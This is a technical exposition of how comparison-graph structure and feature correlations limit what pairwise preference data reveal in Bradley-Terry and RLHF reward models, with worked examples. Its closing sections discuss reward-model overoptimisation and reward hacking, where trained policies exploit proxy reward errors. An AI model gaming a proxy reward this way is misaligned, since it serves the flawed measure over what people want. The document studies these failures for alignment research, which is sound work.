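The 1/λ₂ bound treats every direction as if it were measured as imprecisely as the worst one. For ten items, λ₂ is about 20 times smaller for the path than for the complete graph, but the total squared score error is only 3.7 times larger when votes are nearly even. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the error scales with the sum of all the 1/λᵢ, which grows as d³/n on a path, their lower rate.

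If each edge of the comparison graph is treated as a wire whose conductance equals the edge's weight, mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), then for large samples the variance of the estimated difference between two items is the resistance between them. Resistances along a path add up, which is why the difference between the items at its ends is estimated so imprecisely. Extra routes lower the resistance, so votes on A–C and C–B also improve the estimate of the difference between A and B.

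Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with many votes per edge, the relative error in the items' strengths scales with the square root of resistance, and that no method can do much better. On a path with a fixed number of votes per edge, an earlier eigenvalue-based bound on the error grows as d², while the resistance bound grows only as √d. On a star, the resistance bound does not grow with d, because any two items are at most two edges apart.

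Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, extended this kind of result to nearly arbitrary graphs. If R is the resistance between two items and λ₂ the second eigenvalue of the full information matrix (not divided by n), the error in their score difference is at most of the order of

√(R log d) + (log d)²/λ₂,

for all pairs at once and with high probability. This requires scores in a bounded range and a λ₂ much larger than (log d)². The first term is specific to the pair. The second comes from the curvature that the straight-line approximation leaves out, and it depends on the whole graph, so a bottleneck elsewhere can weaken the guarantee even for a pair with many votes.

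They also show that in a well-connected graph with at most one vote per pair, the resistance between items i and j (with every edge weighted equally) is close to 1/kᵢ + 1/kⱼ, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of comparisons involving each item. The resistance in such a graph therefore depends mainly on how many comparisons each item appears in, and little on whether the two were compared with each other.

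### When the votes are far from even

So far the unweighted Laplacian has been a fair substitute for the Fisher information because the votes were close to even. Shah and colleagues account for uneven votes with a separate factor that depends on the range of scores. If the scores run from −B to B, this factor is roughly e^(4B) in their upper bound on the squared score error. The bound in effect treats every compared pair as if its votes might be as one-sided as those between the best and worst items, even if nobody compared those two.

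Bong and Rinaldo use the Fisher information, which weights each edge by the pair's p(1 − p). Their bound is proportional to κd/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is now the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix divided by n. κ is the largest ratio, in any direction, of the unweighted Laplacian to this matrix. It is at most 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided pair that people compared, so extreme gaps between items that were never compared do not affect it.

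Their example is a ranking in which each of d evenly spaced items is compared only with those within W places of it, as when a chess site matches players of similar strength. The factor e^(4B) then drops to e^(4BW/d). Suppose the scores run from −3 to 3 and each item is compared only with those within a tenth of the list. The best item would beat the worst 99.8% of the time, but in the most uneven comparison actually made, the stronger item wins about 65% of the time. The factor falls from about 163,000 to 3.3.

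These are factors in upper bounds, and the actual errors differ by much less. Bong and Rinaldo checked the rates in simulations with 100 items and five votes per compared pair. As the range of scores widened, the measured error grew at a rate much closer to their bound than to the earlier one. Their theorem measures large errors roughly by their square roots, so its guarantee is looser when the estimates are very poor. λ₂ also limits the chance that no finite estimate exists. If λ₂ is at least 2(log d)/n, the Zermelo–Ford condition fails with probability at most 2/√d.

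The weights can reverse the ranking of graphs. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that when a design has only as many compared pairs as free scores, every D-optimal design is a path. A connected graph with so few pairs has no loops, so the determinant to maximise is proportional to the product of the edge weights. Since p(1 − p) shrinks as the gap between two items' scores grows, the product is largest when each item is compared with its neighbours in the true order.

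For three items with equal gaps, this path beats every other design, including those that also compare the top item with the bottom one, once the gap between neighbours exceeds 1.06. At that gap, the higher of two neighbours is preferred 74% of the time. Beyond it, every vote comparing the top item with the bottom one would add more information if it went to a pair of neighbours instead.

Such a design requires a rough order of the items before the votes come in. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that this order could come from the data, with each round comparing items whose current estimates are close, but they leave the theory of such adaptive designs open.

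## From fixed items to features of responses

To score responses that nobody has compared, a reward model assigns weights to features and uses the same weights for every response. Write φ(x, y) for the list of features of response y to prompt x, and θ for the weights (w in the formulas so far). The linear reward model is

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y),

which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed RLHF under this assumption, treating φ as frozen so that only θ has to be estimated. According to Liu and colleagues, φ can be the network's final internal state at the end of the response or an average over its tokens. It has 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

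Sharing weights reduces the number of unknowns. The 50,000 isolated pairs in the earlier example involve 100,000 unknown scores, but a linear model on LLaMA 7B's features has only 4,096 unknown weights, so there are about twelve comparisons per weight.

This approach requires assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of these particular features. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that fitting a linear layer to a frozen network does not establish this. If the assumption is false, some of the error may remain no matter how many preferences developers collect.

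### A disconnected graph can be enough

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four items and two yes-or-no features. Suppose the items are answers and the features are accuracy and length. Answer P is neither accurate nor long (0, 0), Q is both (1, 1), R is only long (0, 1) and S is only accurate (1, 0). People compare only P with Q and R with S. If each answer had its own free score, no number of votes would show whether P or S ranks higher.

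Suppose people prefer Q to P with probability 0.8 and S to R with probability 0.6. The first preference gives θ₁ + θ₂ = log 4 = 1.39, and the second gives θ₁ − θ₂ = log 1.5 = 0.41. Solving the two equations gives θ₁ = 0.90 and θ₂ = 0.49. S scores 0.90 above P, so people should prefer S to P 71% of the time. The two pairs could even be answers to different prompts, and the weights could then be used to score new answers to either prompt.

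All this assumes that accuracy adds as much to the score of a long answer as to that of a short one. If we add a third feature for answers that are both accurate and long, there are three unknown weights but still only two equations.

Li and Xu's general condition amounts to requiring that no weighted sum of the features, other than the one with all weights zero, is constant within every connected piece of the comparison graph. A connected graph can fail this condition. Suppose people compare three answers in a chain, with accuracy and length of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The votes determine the scores of all three, but accuracy minus length is zero for each, so the votes can't determine the two weights separately or the score of an answer with features (1, 0).

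### Which differences the pairs must span

The preference probability on a compared pair determines θᵀδ, where δ is the feature difference. Two weight vectors θ and θ + v therefore give the same probabilities on all the compared pairs exactly when vᵀδ = 0 for every one of them. The weights are identifiable if only v = 0 satisfies this, which means that the feature differences span the whole feature space. Define the covariance of the feature differences as

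Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ.

We take the average of the δᵢ to be zero, since the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Because vᵀΣv is the average of (vᵀδᵢ)², the spanning condition holds exactly when every eigenvalue of Σ is positive.

A new pair can be scored without identifying all of θ. If its feature difference is a weighted sum of compared differences, δ = Σᵢ aᵢδᵢ, then its reward gap is Σᵢ aᵢθᵀδᵢ, and the preference probabilities determine every term. Adding up score differences along a path in a comparison graph is the special case in which each aᵢ is 1 or −1. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point for learning from reward differences. Some directions of θ remain undetermined, but they do not affect the reward gaps between responses that the data-collecting model can produce.

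A feature that has the same value in both responses cancels in the difference δ. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), so δ is (0, 1) and the comparison provides no information about the first weight. The same happens in the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, because the features that distinguish poems from code are the same for both responses in every pair.

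A feature's frequency is therefore a poor guide to how much the pairs reveal about it. If each response independently has the feature with probability q, the two responses in a pair differ in it with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 50% but about 2% when q is 1% or 99%, so a feature that nearly every response has is as hard to learn about as one that hardly any response has.

Lee and colleagues tested what is lost through this cancellation when numerical ratings are available. They fitted linear models either to the ratings themselves or to differences between ratings for the same prompt, using squared error instead of Bradley-Terry labels. In simulations without prompt-specific shifts, fitting the ratings directly led to better choices in every instance where the relevant feature varied within prompts. With larger shifts, fitting the differences led to better choices, because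 taking differences removes the shifts.

They also tried 3,072 frozen features from a Llama model, with ratings from three existing reward models on 800 training prompts. Once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses, fitting differences led to significantly better choices for all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%. Typical preference data have two responses per prompt, so this result does not show that fitting differences is better there.

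### A bound that depends on direction

Even when the differences span every direction, some directions may vary so little that their weights are poorly estimated. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues expresses this as a bound. Let d be the number of features, B a known limit on the length of θ, and θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate within that limit. For any ν > 0, with probability at least 1 − α,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ) + ν‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ C² [(d + log(1/α))/(γ²n) + νB²].

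C is a constant, and γ is the smallest variance a single vote could have. The first term on the left is the squared error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the compared pairs. The lemma therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the data. An error in θ̂ along a direction where Σ is small adds little to this average, so the error can be large without violating the bound. The ν term covers directions in which Σ is zero, and ν can be set to zero if there are none.

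To bound the error for a chosen pair, let M be Σ with ν added to each diagonal entry. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|δᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(δᵀM⁻¹δ) × √(right-hand side of the lemma).

If δ lies along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, the first factor is ‖δ‖/√(s + ν). When ν is negligible, the error can be ten times as large in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. If s is zero, the bound is at least C‖δ‖B for every n.

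The lemma is more useful for showing how the error scales than as an error bar. C is unspecified, and γ treats every vote as if it might be as one-sided as the largest possible reward gap allows. If that gap is 3, 1/γ is about 22, compared with 4 for even votes. (Zhu and colleagues write γ as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L limits the length of φ. Since two such vectors can differ by 2L, the exponents should be 2LB and −2LB, which is what Latham and Moharrami use with L = 1.)

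The result also assumes fixed features. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, continued to adjust φ while learning the reward. Latham and Moharrami warn that the bound does not automatically apply to networks trained this way, and that even a model that could produce every possible response may generate data with very small eigenvalues, which makes the guarantee weak.

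### Two features that usually move together

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let accuracy have weight 0.3 and length have weight 0.1. Scale both so that their differences across the compared pairs have variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between these differences. Typical reward gaps are then about 0.3 to 0.4, so most votes are close to even and p(1 − p) is about ¼. The Fisher information per comparison is

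I = ¼ [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]].

This matrix has eigenvalue (1 + ρ)/4 for the eigenvector (1, 1) and (1 − ρ)/4 for (1, −1). When δ is either eigenvector, the estimated reward gap after n comparisons has variance equal to the squared length of δ, which is 2, divided by n times the eigenvalue. This gives 8/((1 + ρ)n) for δ = (1, 1) and 8/((1 − ρ)n) for δ = (1, −1).

The difference (1, −1) comes from comparing an accurate short answer with an inaccurate long one. The true reward gap is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in favour of the accurate answer. If the estimated gap is negative, the reward model scores the inaccurate answer higher. The table uses n = 1,000 and the normal approximation.

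| Correlation ρ | Minimum eigenvalue | Standard error, δ = (1, 1) | Standard error, δ = (1, −1) | Chance of wrong sign, δ = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.283 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.894 | 41% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.063 | unbounded | not identified |

At ρ = 0.9, the reward model has about a one in four chance of ranking the two answers wrongly. If each feature difference is either 1 or −1, the differences in accuracy and length have opposite signs in only 5% of pairs, so only about 50 of the 1,000 votes help estimate the contrast between the two features. Reducing the chance of a wrong ranking to 1%, its level at ρ = 0, would take 10,000 comparisons at ρ = 0.9 and 100,000 at ρ = 0.99.

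As ρ approaches 1, the standard error for (1, −1) grows without limit, while the one for (1, 1) falls slightly. At ρ = 1 the likelihood depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the votes no longer identify the two weights separately.

As with the comparison graphs, new votes on the same kinds of pair would not reveal the problem. The squared error in the reward gap, averaged over such pairs, is 8/n for every ρ below 1, a typical error of 0.089. Li and Xu prove a related result for linear rewards in general. With enough votes, their lower bound on the worst-case prediction loss for compared pairs depends on the number of weights and votes, but not on how small the eigenvalues are.

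### The variance for a particular pair

The same calculation works for any number of features. For large n, the covariance of θ̂ is approximately I⁻¹/n. The error in the predicted gap for a fixed δ is δᵀ(θ̂ − θ), so its variance is

E[δᵀ(θ̂ − θ)(θ̂ − θ)ᵀδ] = δᵀI⁻¹δ/n.

If u₁, u₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of I, scaled to length 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, this equals

Σⱼ (uⱼᵀδ)²/(nλⱼ).

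Each term is the part of δ along one eigenvector divided by the information in that direction. A direction with little information adds a lot to the variance only if the new pair differs in that direction. Li and Xu derive the same expression from the Cramér–Rao inequality, so no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance.

The minimum eigenvalue gives only an upper limit on the variance, ‖δ‖²/(nλ_min), which is reached when δ lies entirely along the weakest direction. This limit can be badly misleading if we know which pairs the reward model will have to rank. Suppose all of them have δ = (1, 1). The dataset with ρ = 0.99 has a minimum eigenvalue 100 times smaller than the one with ρ = 0, but its standard error is lower (0.063 against 0.089), so choosing by minimum eigenvalue would pick the worse dataset.

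With thousands of network features, the problem is more serious. If there are fewer comparisons than features, the minimum eigenvalue is zero, but this does not affect new pairs whose feature differences lie in the span of the differences already compared. For these pairs, the prediction variance formula, δᵀI⁻¹δ, uses only the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Unlike the minimum eigenvalue, the prediction variance does not depend on the features' units, because the resulting changes in δ and I cancel.

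For a set of new pairs whose differences have covariance Σ_new, the average variance is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of I⁻¹Σ_new, divided by n. In the example with ρ = 0.9, the typical error rises from 0.089 to 0.205 if accuracy and length are uncorrelated in the new pairs, even though each has the same spread as before. When the new differences aren't known in advance, for instance because a policy trained on the reward will produce them, the minimum eigenvalue is more relevant because it limits the error for the worst difference of a given magnitude.

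Extra votes in a direction that is already well measured do not help elsewhere. Li and Xu show this by returning to the four answers P, Q, R and S, with one vote on P–Q and all the others on R–S. If votes are close to even, the formula gives a standard error of 2 for the gap between P and Q, whether R–S has ten votes or a million. (A single vote is far too few for the normal approximation, so the 2 mainly indicates that the gap is almost unknown.)

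The calculation has to use the difference between the two responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for linear rewards. In simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time. But to compare two responses, the paper adds the variances of their rewards, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models and are therefore independent. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, however, so their errors are generally correlated even if the responses are independent.

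At ρ = 0.9, responses with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a reward variance of 0.021. Adding the two variances gives a standard error of 0.205 for the reward gap, but the correct value is 0.283, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only 84% of the time. For responses (1, 0) and (0, −1), the sum is the same but the correct standard error is 0.065, so the interval would be three times as wide as it should be. Their paper also gives an upper bound for dependent answers, which doesn't understate the uncertainty but can make the interval even wider.

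### What fills a weak direction

A ridge penalty, which subtracts (κ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, reduces the variance in weak directions by pulling their weights towards zero. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood is approximately a constant minus (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀI(θ − θ̂). Setting the slope of the penalised version to zero multiplies the part of θ̂ along eigenvector j by

nλⱼ/(nλⱼ + κ).

In the example with ρ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, nλⱼ is 475 in the strong direction and 25 in the weak one. A penalty of κ = 25 shrinks the estimated sum of the weights by 5% and their estimated difference by half. This penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, which is reasonable for true weights of 0.3 and 0.1. It reduces the typical error in the gap for (1, −1) from 0.283 to 0.173. But halving the estimated difference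 does not change its sign, so the reward model still scores the inaccurate answer higher 24% of the time.

If ρ = 1, the penalty gives the two features equal weight, but only because they have the same scale. If we double the numbers that represent accuracy, every compared difference becomes a multiple of (2, 1). The smallest weights that fit the votes are then also proportional to (2, 1), so accuracy accounts for four fifths of every reward gap instead of half, even though the votes haven't changed. In a frozen language model, pretraining determines these scales, so it affects how the reward is divided between two inseparable features.

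Without a penalty, each gradient step changes θ by a multiple of Σᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)δᵢ, a weighted sum of the compared differences. The unidentified part of θ, which is at right angles to all these differences, therefore keeps its initial value. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a similar limit for direct preference optimization, where comparisons can identify only the span of a set of vectors, one for each pair. Each vector contains the rates at which the model's relative preference between the two responses changes with its parameters. In the linear case, these vectors are multiples of the feature differences. When developers train a whole network, the initial values come mostly from pretraining, so its influence probably persists where the comparisons provide little information.

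Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found persistent differences of this kind. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings, then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. The language models already differed in this way before reward training.

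With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to overcome most of it. Reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those based on the other two after 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included an extra penalty that preserved the network's ability to generate text and may also have helped preserve its earlier preferences.

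These results fit the idea that pretraining determines the reward in directions where the comparisons carry little information, since identical votes led to different rewards and more votes usually brought those rewards closer together. But they do not test the idea directly. Christian and colleagues did not measure how much the training pairs varied between achievement and relationships, and a short training run with small steps could also leave inherited preferences in place even where the data are informative. Measuring that variation and adding pairs that contrast the two kinds of value would help separate these explanations.

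## What happens when a policy is trained on a poorly covered reward

Errors in weak directions barely show up on test pairs that resemble the training pairs, but training a policy on the reward changes which responses the reward model has to score. The policy produces more responses with high estimated rewards, and an estimate can be high because people would like the response or because the reward model overrates it. The policy therefore moves towards overrated responses, and the errors stop averaging out.

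### How training selects errors

The earlier reward has weight 0.3 on accuracy and 0.1 on length, and is fitted to 1,000 comparisons in which the two features have correlation ρ. Suppose that in the reference policy's responses to a prompt, accuracy and length are independent, unlike in the compared pairs, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Training with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of strength τ multiplies each response's probability by exp(θ̂ᵀφ/τ), up to rescaling. This moves the average features from zero to θ̂/τ, so the estimated reward rises by θ̂ᵀθ̂/τ and the true reward by θᵀθ̂/τ.

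The estimate is θ̂ = θ + e, where the error e averages to zero over repeated datasets. The average true gain is ‖θ‖²/τ, but the average estimated gain is (‖θ‖² + E‖e‖²)/τ. The extra term appears because the policy moves in the direction of e, whatever that direction is.

Here ‖θ‖² is 0.10, while E‖e‖² is 0.008 at ρ = 0, 0.042 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.40 at ρ = 0.99. The reward model therefore overstates the gain by 8%, 42% and 400%, respectively. At ρ = 0.9, the weak direction accounts for 95% of the overstatement. At ρ = 0.99, θᵀθ̂ is negative for about 13% of datasets, and training on those rewards makes the policy worse, however small the update.

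*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this problem a reward-model generalization gap, meaning that the model predicts preferences less well on the optimised policy's responses than on the comparison data. An inaccurate reward does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant shift, which leaves the ranking intact. The harm comes from errors that favour particular responses, because training then makes those responses more common.

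### One misleading vote

Zhu and colleagues constructed an example (Theorem 3.9) in which adding data never removes the problem. One prompt has four possible responses with two relevant features, whose true weights are θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.1. A third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero, as their theory requires. Of the n comparisons people make, n − 1 are between y₁ and y₂, and one is between y₂ and y₃.

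| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if y₂ beats y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The estimates in the table are for large n. Since y₁ and y₂ differ only in the second feature, the many votes between them determine θ₂ accurately. The single vote between y₂ and y₃ is the only evidence about θ₁. People are more likely to prefer y₃, but y₂ wins that vote with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If y₂ wins, raising θ₁ always increases the likelihood, and only the limit of 2 on the length of θ keeps the estimate finite.

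A policy that picks the highest estimate then chooses y₁ instead of y₄ and loses 1.0 in true reward. For large n this happens about 27% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.27. The proof uses a looser calculation, 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, to show that the expected loss stays above 0.1.

The example depends on one pair getting a single vote however large the dataset becomes. If that pair received even 1% of the votes, the estimate of θ₁ would become accurate as the dataset grew. The example is still relevant to language models, because a dataset with thousands of features may contain only a handful of pairs that separate some of them.

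### Scoring policies by a low estimate

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism, which scores a policy by a low estimate of its reward that falls as uncertainty rises. It starts from a confidence set containing every θ, within the length limit, that satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

Here M is the covariance of the compared feature differences with ν added to each diagonal entry, and f² is the error bound from the paper's Lemma 3.1. With high probability, the set contains the true weights. It is narrow in directions that the pairs cover well and wide in directions that they cover poorly.

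Let φ̄_π be the average features of the responses that policy π gives, and let v be a fixed reference vector. The pessimistic value of π is its lowest reward, relative to v, under any weights in the set. Ignoring the length limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ̄_π − v) − f √((φ̄_π − v)ᵀM⁻¹(φ̄_π − v)).

The square root is the coverage term. It has the same form as the standard error of a predicted reward gap, except that M replaces the Fisher information.

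In the four-response example, take v = 0 and a negligible ν. The penalty for y₄ is then about f, which shrinks as 1/√n. The penalties for y₁ and y₂ are about f√n and do not shrink, because each depends on the single vote. Even if the unspecified constant C in the bound were only 1, f√n would be at least 6.9, far more than the misleading estimate of 1.46. The pessimistic policy therefore avoids y₁ and y₂. It chooses y₃ while f is above roughly 0.1 and switches to y₄ once f is smaller. With f√n = 6.9, the switch would take about 4,800 votes, and until then the policy loses 0.1 in reward.

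Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss in general. Write J for the true value relative to v, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the pessimistic one. The loss splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, since Ĵ is a minimum over that set. Only the underestimate of the best policy remains, so

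loss ≤ 2f √((φ̄* − v)ᵀM⁻¹(φ̄* − v)),

where φ̄* is the average for π*. The data have to cover the best policy, but they don't have to cover every bad response that might look attractive. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. If the best responses lie in a weak direction, the bound is large and pessimism may never find them.

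Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can improve on this rate in general. If the coverage term for the best policy is at most Λ, the worst-case loss is at least of order Λ√(d/n) for large enough n, where d is the number of features. This matches the upper bound apart from constants and the confidence level. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. One response to each prompt is slightly better or slightly worse than its main alternative, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the votes involve it. Detecting a gap of size Δ takes about 1/Δ² relevant votes, so doubling Λ cuts the number of relevant votes to a quarter and doubles the smallest detectable gap.

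### Why the penalty needs a reference vector

Comparisons only provide information about differences between responses, but φ̄_π describes the responses themselves. Without v, a feature that all the responses share can make the penalty large. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), as in the earlier example, the first weight stays unknown but cannot affect the choice between them.

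With v = 0 and ν = 0.01, the coverage term is 10.05 for the response (1, 1), and it grows without limit as ν approaches zero. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature and reduces the term to just under 1. Subtracting the same v from every policy doesn't change their estimated ranking, but it changes the penalties, so it may change which policy is chosen. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Another option is to use the average features of the reference policy's responses, so that the penalty measures uncertainty about the improvement over that policy.

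### Does staying near the reference policy help?

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest that the penalty developers already use to keep the policy close to the original can play a similar role. This is plausible when the original policy also generated the responses being compared.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee of this kind. Suppose every estimated reward lies between −R and R. The trained policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, so the KL divergence between them is at most 2R/τ. If no policy within that distance makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference policy does, the loss is at most of order K times the typical reward error on the reference policy's responses.

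This works well in the normal-distribution example when the compared responses are independent draws from the reference policy. A direction with little variation among the pairs then also has little variation in the reference policy, so moving far along it requires a large KL divergence. With 1,000 comparisons, the reward model overstates the gain by 0.004/τ for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.99 that is only 5% of the true gain, compared with 400% when accuracy and length were independent in the reference policy.

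In that other case, the KL penalty is the same for moves of equal size along (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the error variance is 199 times larger along (1, −1). This mismatch is likely when a preference dataset is reused, because other models wrote the responses. The penalty can also discourage harmless changes. For example, opening every answer with the same unusual greeting changes the policy's response probabilities a lot, but may barely change the features that matter to the reward.

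A small KL divergence also allows large changes in the probabilities of rare responses. Raising one response from a probability of one in a million to 10% makes it 100,000 times as likely, but requires a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence). With R = 3 and τ = 0.1, the guarantee allows 60 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that K can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. They conjecture that the penalty cannot replace explicit pessimism when the data cover only the best policy.

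*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score that favours the rare third response. If we take the spurious scores to be 0, 0 and 1, average acceptability is 0.74 before training and 0.82 at τ = 0.1, because the policy mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first. At τ = 0.02 average acceptability falls to 0.47, because the policy now produces the third response 86% of the time, even though the estimated reward has kept rising.

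### Coverage in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model that developers can bound. Its loss depends only on how the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) differs between the two responses in a pair. Suppose the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂. Multiplying the trained policy's probabilities for both by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to a third response, y₃, leaves the loss unchanged, but the KL divergence from the reference policy becomes infinite because that policy never produces y₃.

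The prompt shift c(x) is harmless when it applies to every response. Here a similar shift applies only to the covered responses, so it moves probability to responses outside the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even infinite data leave DPO's policy undetermined on responses the data do not cover. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every response a policy might produce. In practice, shared features can reduce the problem because they let DPO learn about responses absent from the data.

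Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid that combines DPO with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69.0 to 49.0 and raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These results favour controlling the divergence, though the experiment did not measure which feature directions the pairs covered.

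In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define coverage as the ratio of the ideal policy's feature covariance to the sampling policy's, in the direction where that ratio is largest. They prove that when DPO, or any other method, learns only from a fixed dataset of n pairs sampled from the starting policy, its worst-case KL error is at least proportional to this ratio divided by n, once n is large enough. The ratio can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies' weights.

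*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a separate reward model can require fewer comparisons than DPO when the true reward depends on only a few features. But if the reward model cannot represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy, DPO does at least as well with unlimited data, and sometimes better.

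### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the best-known pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained policies on a proxy reward model and evaluated them with a stronger "gold" reward model. The proxy reward kept improving as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward peaked and then fell, according to the account in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Direct methods such as DPO can also overoptimise, even before they finish one pass through the data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

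Recent experiments find similar divergence with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on scores from written grading criteria. In a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Training can raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward at all. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, but the true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The responses also became longer.

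These measurements show that optimisation can make a proxy diverge from what it is meant to measure, but they don't show that poor overlap in comparisons was the cause. Rubric scores can fail for reasons unrelated to pairwise comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. That could happen if apologies usually accompanied better answers in the training pairs, but biased labels could have the same effect.

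### Do overrated responses lie in unfamiliar directions?

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and is trained to keep only the information that predicts preferences. The paper compares responses from four language models before and after reinforcement learning, on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response "hacked" if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off-topic.

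For each response they calculated the Mahalanobis distance in this compressed space,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(s − μ)),

where s represents the response, and μ and S are the mean and covariance for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. A given displacement counts for more if the original responses varied little in that direction. Hacked responses had much larger distances than ordinary ones in all the settings tested, although Miao and colleagues show this only in plots and give no table of distances. Ordinary Euclidean distance did not separate the two groups clearly.

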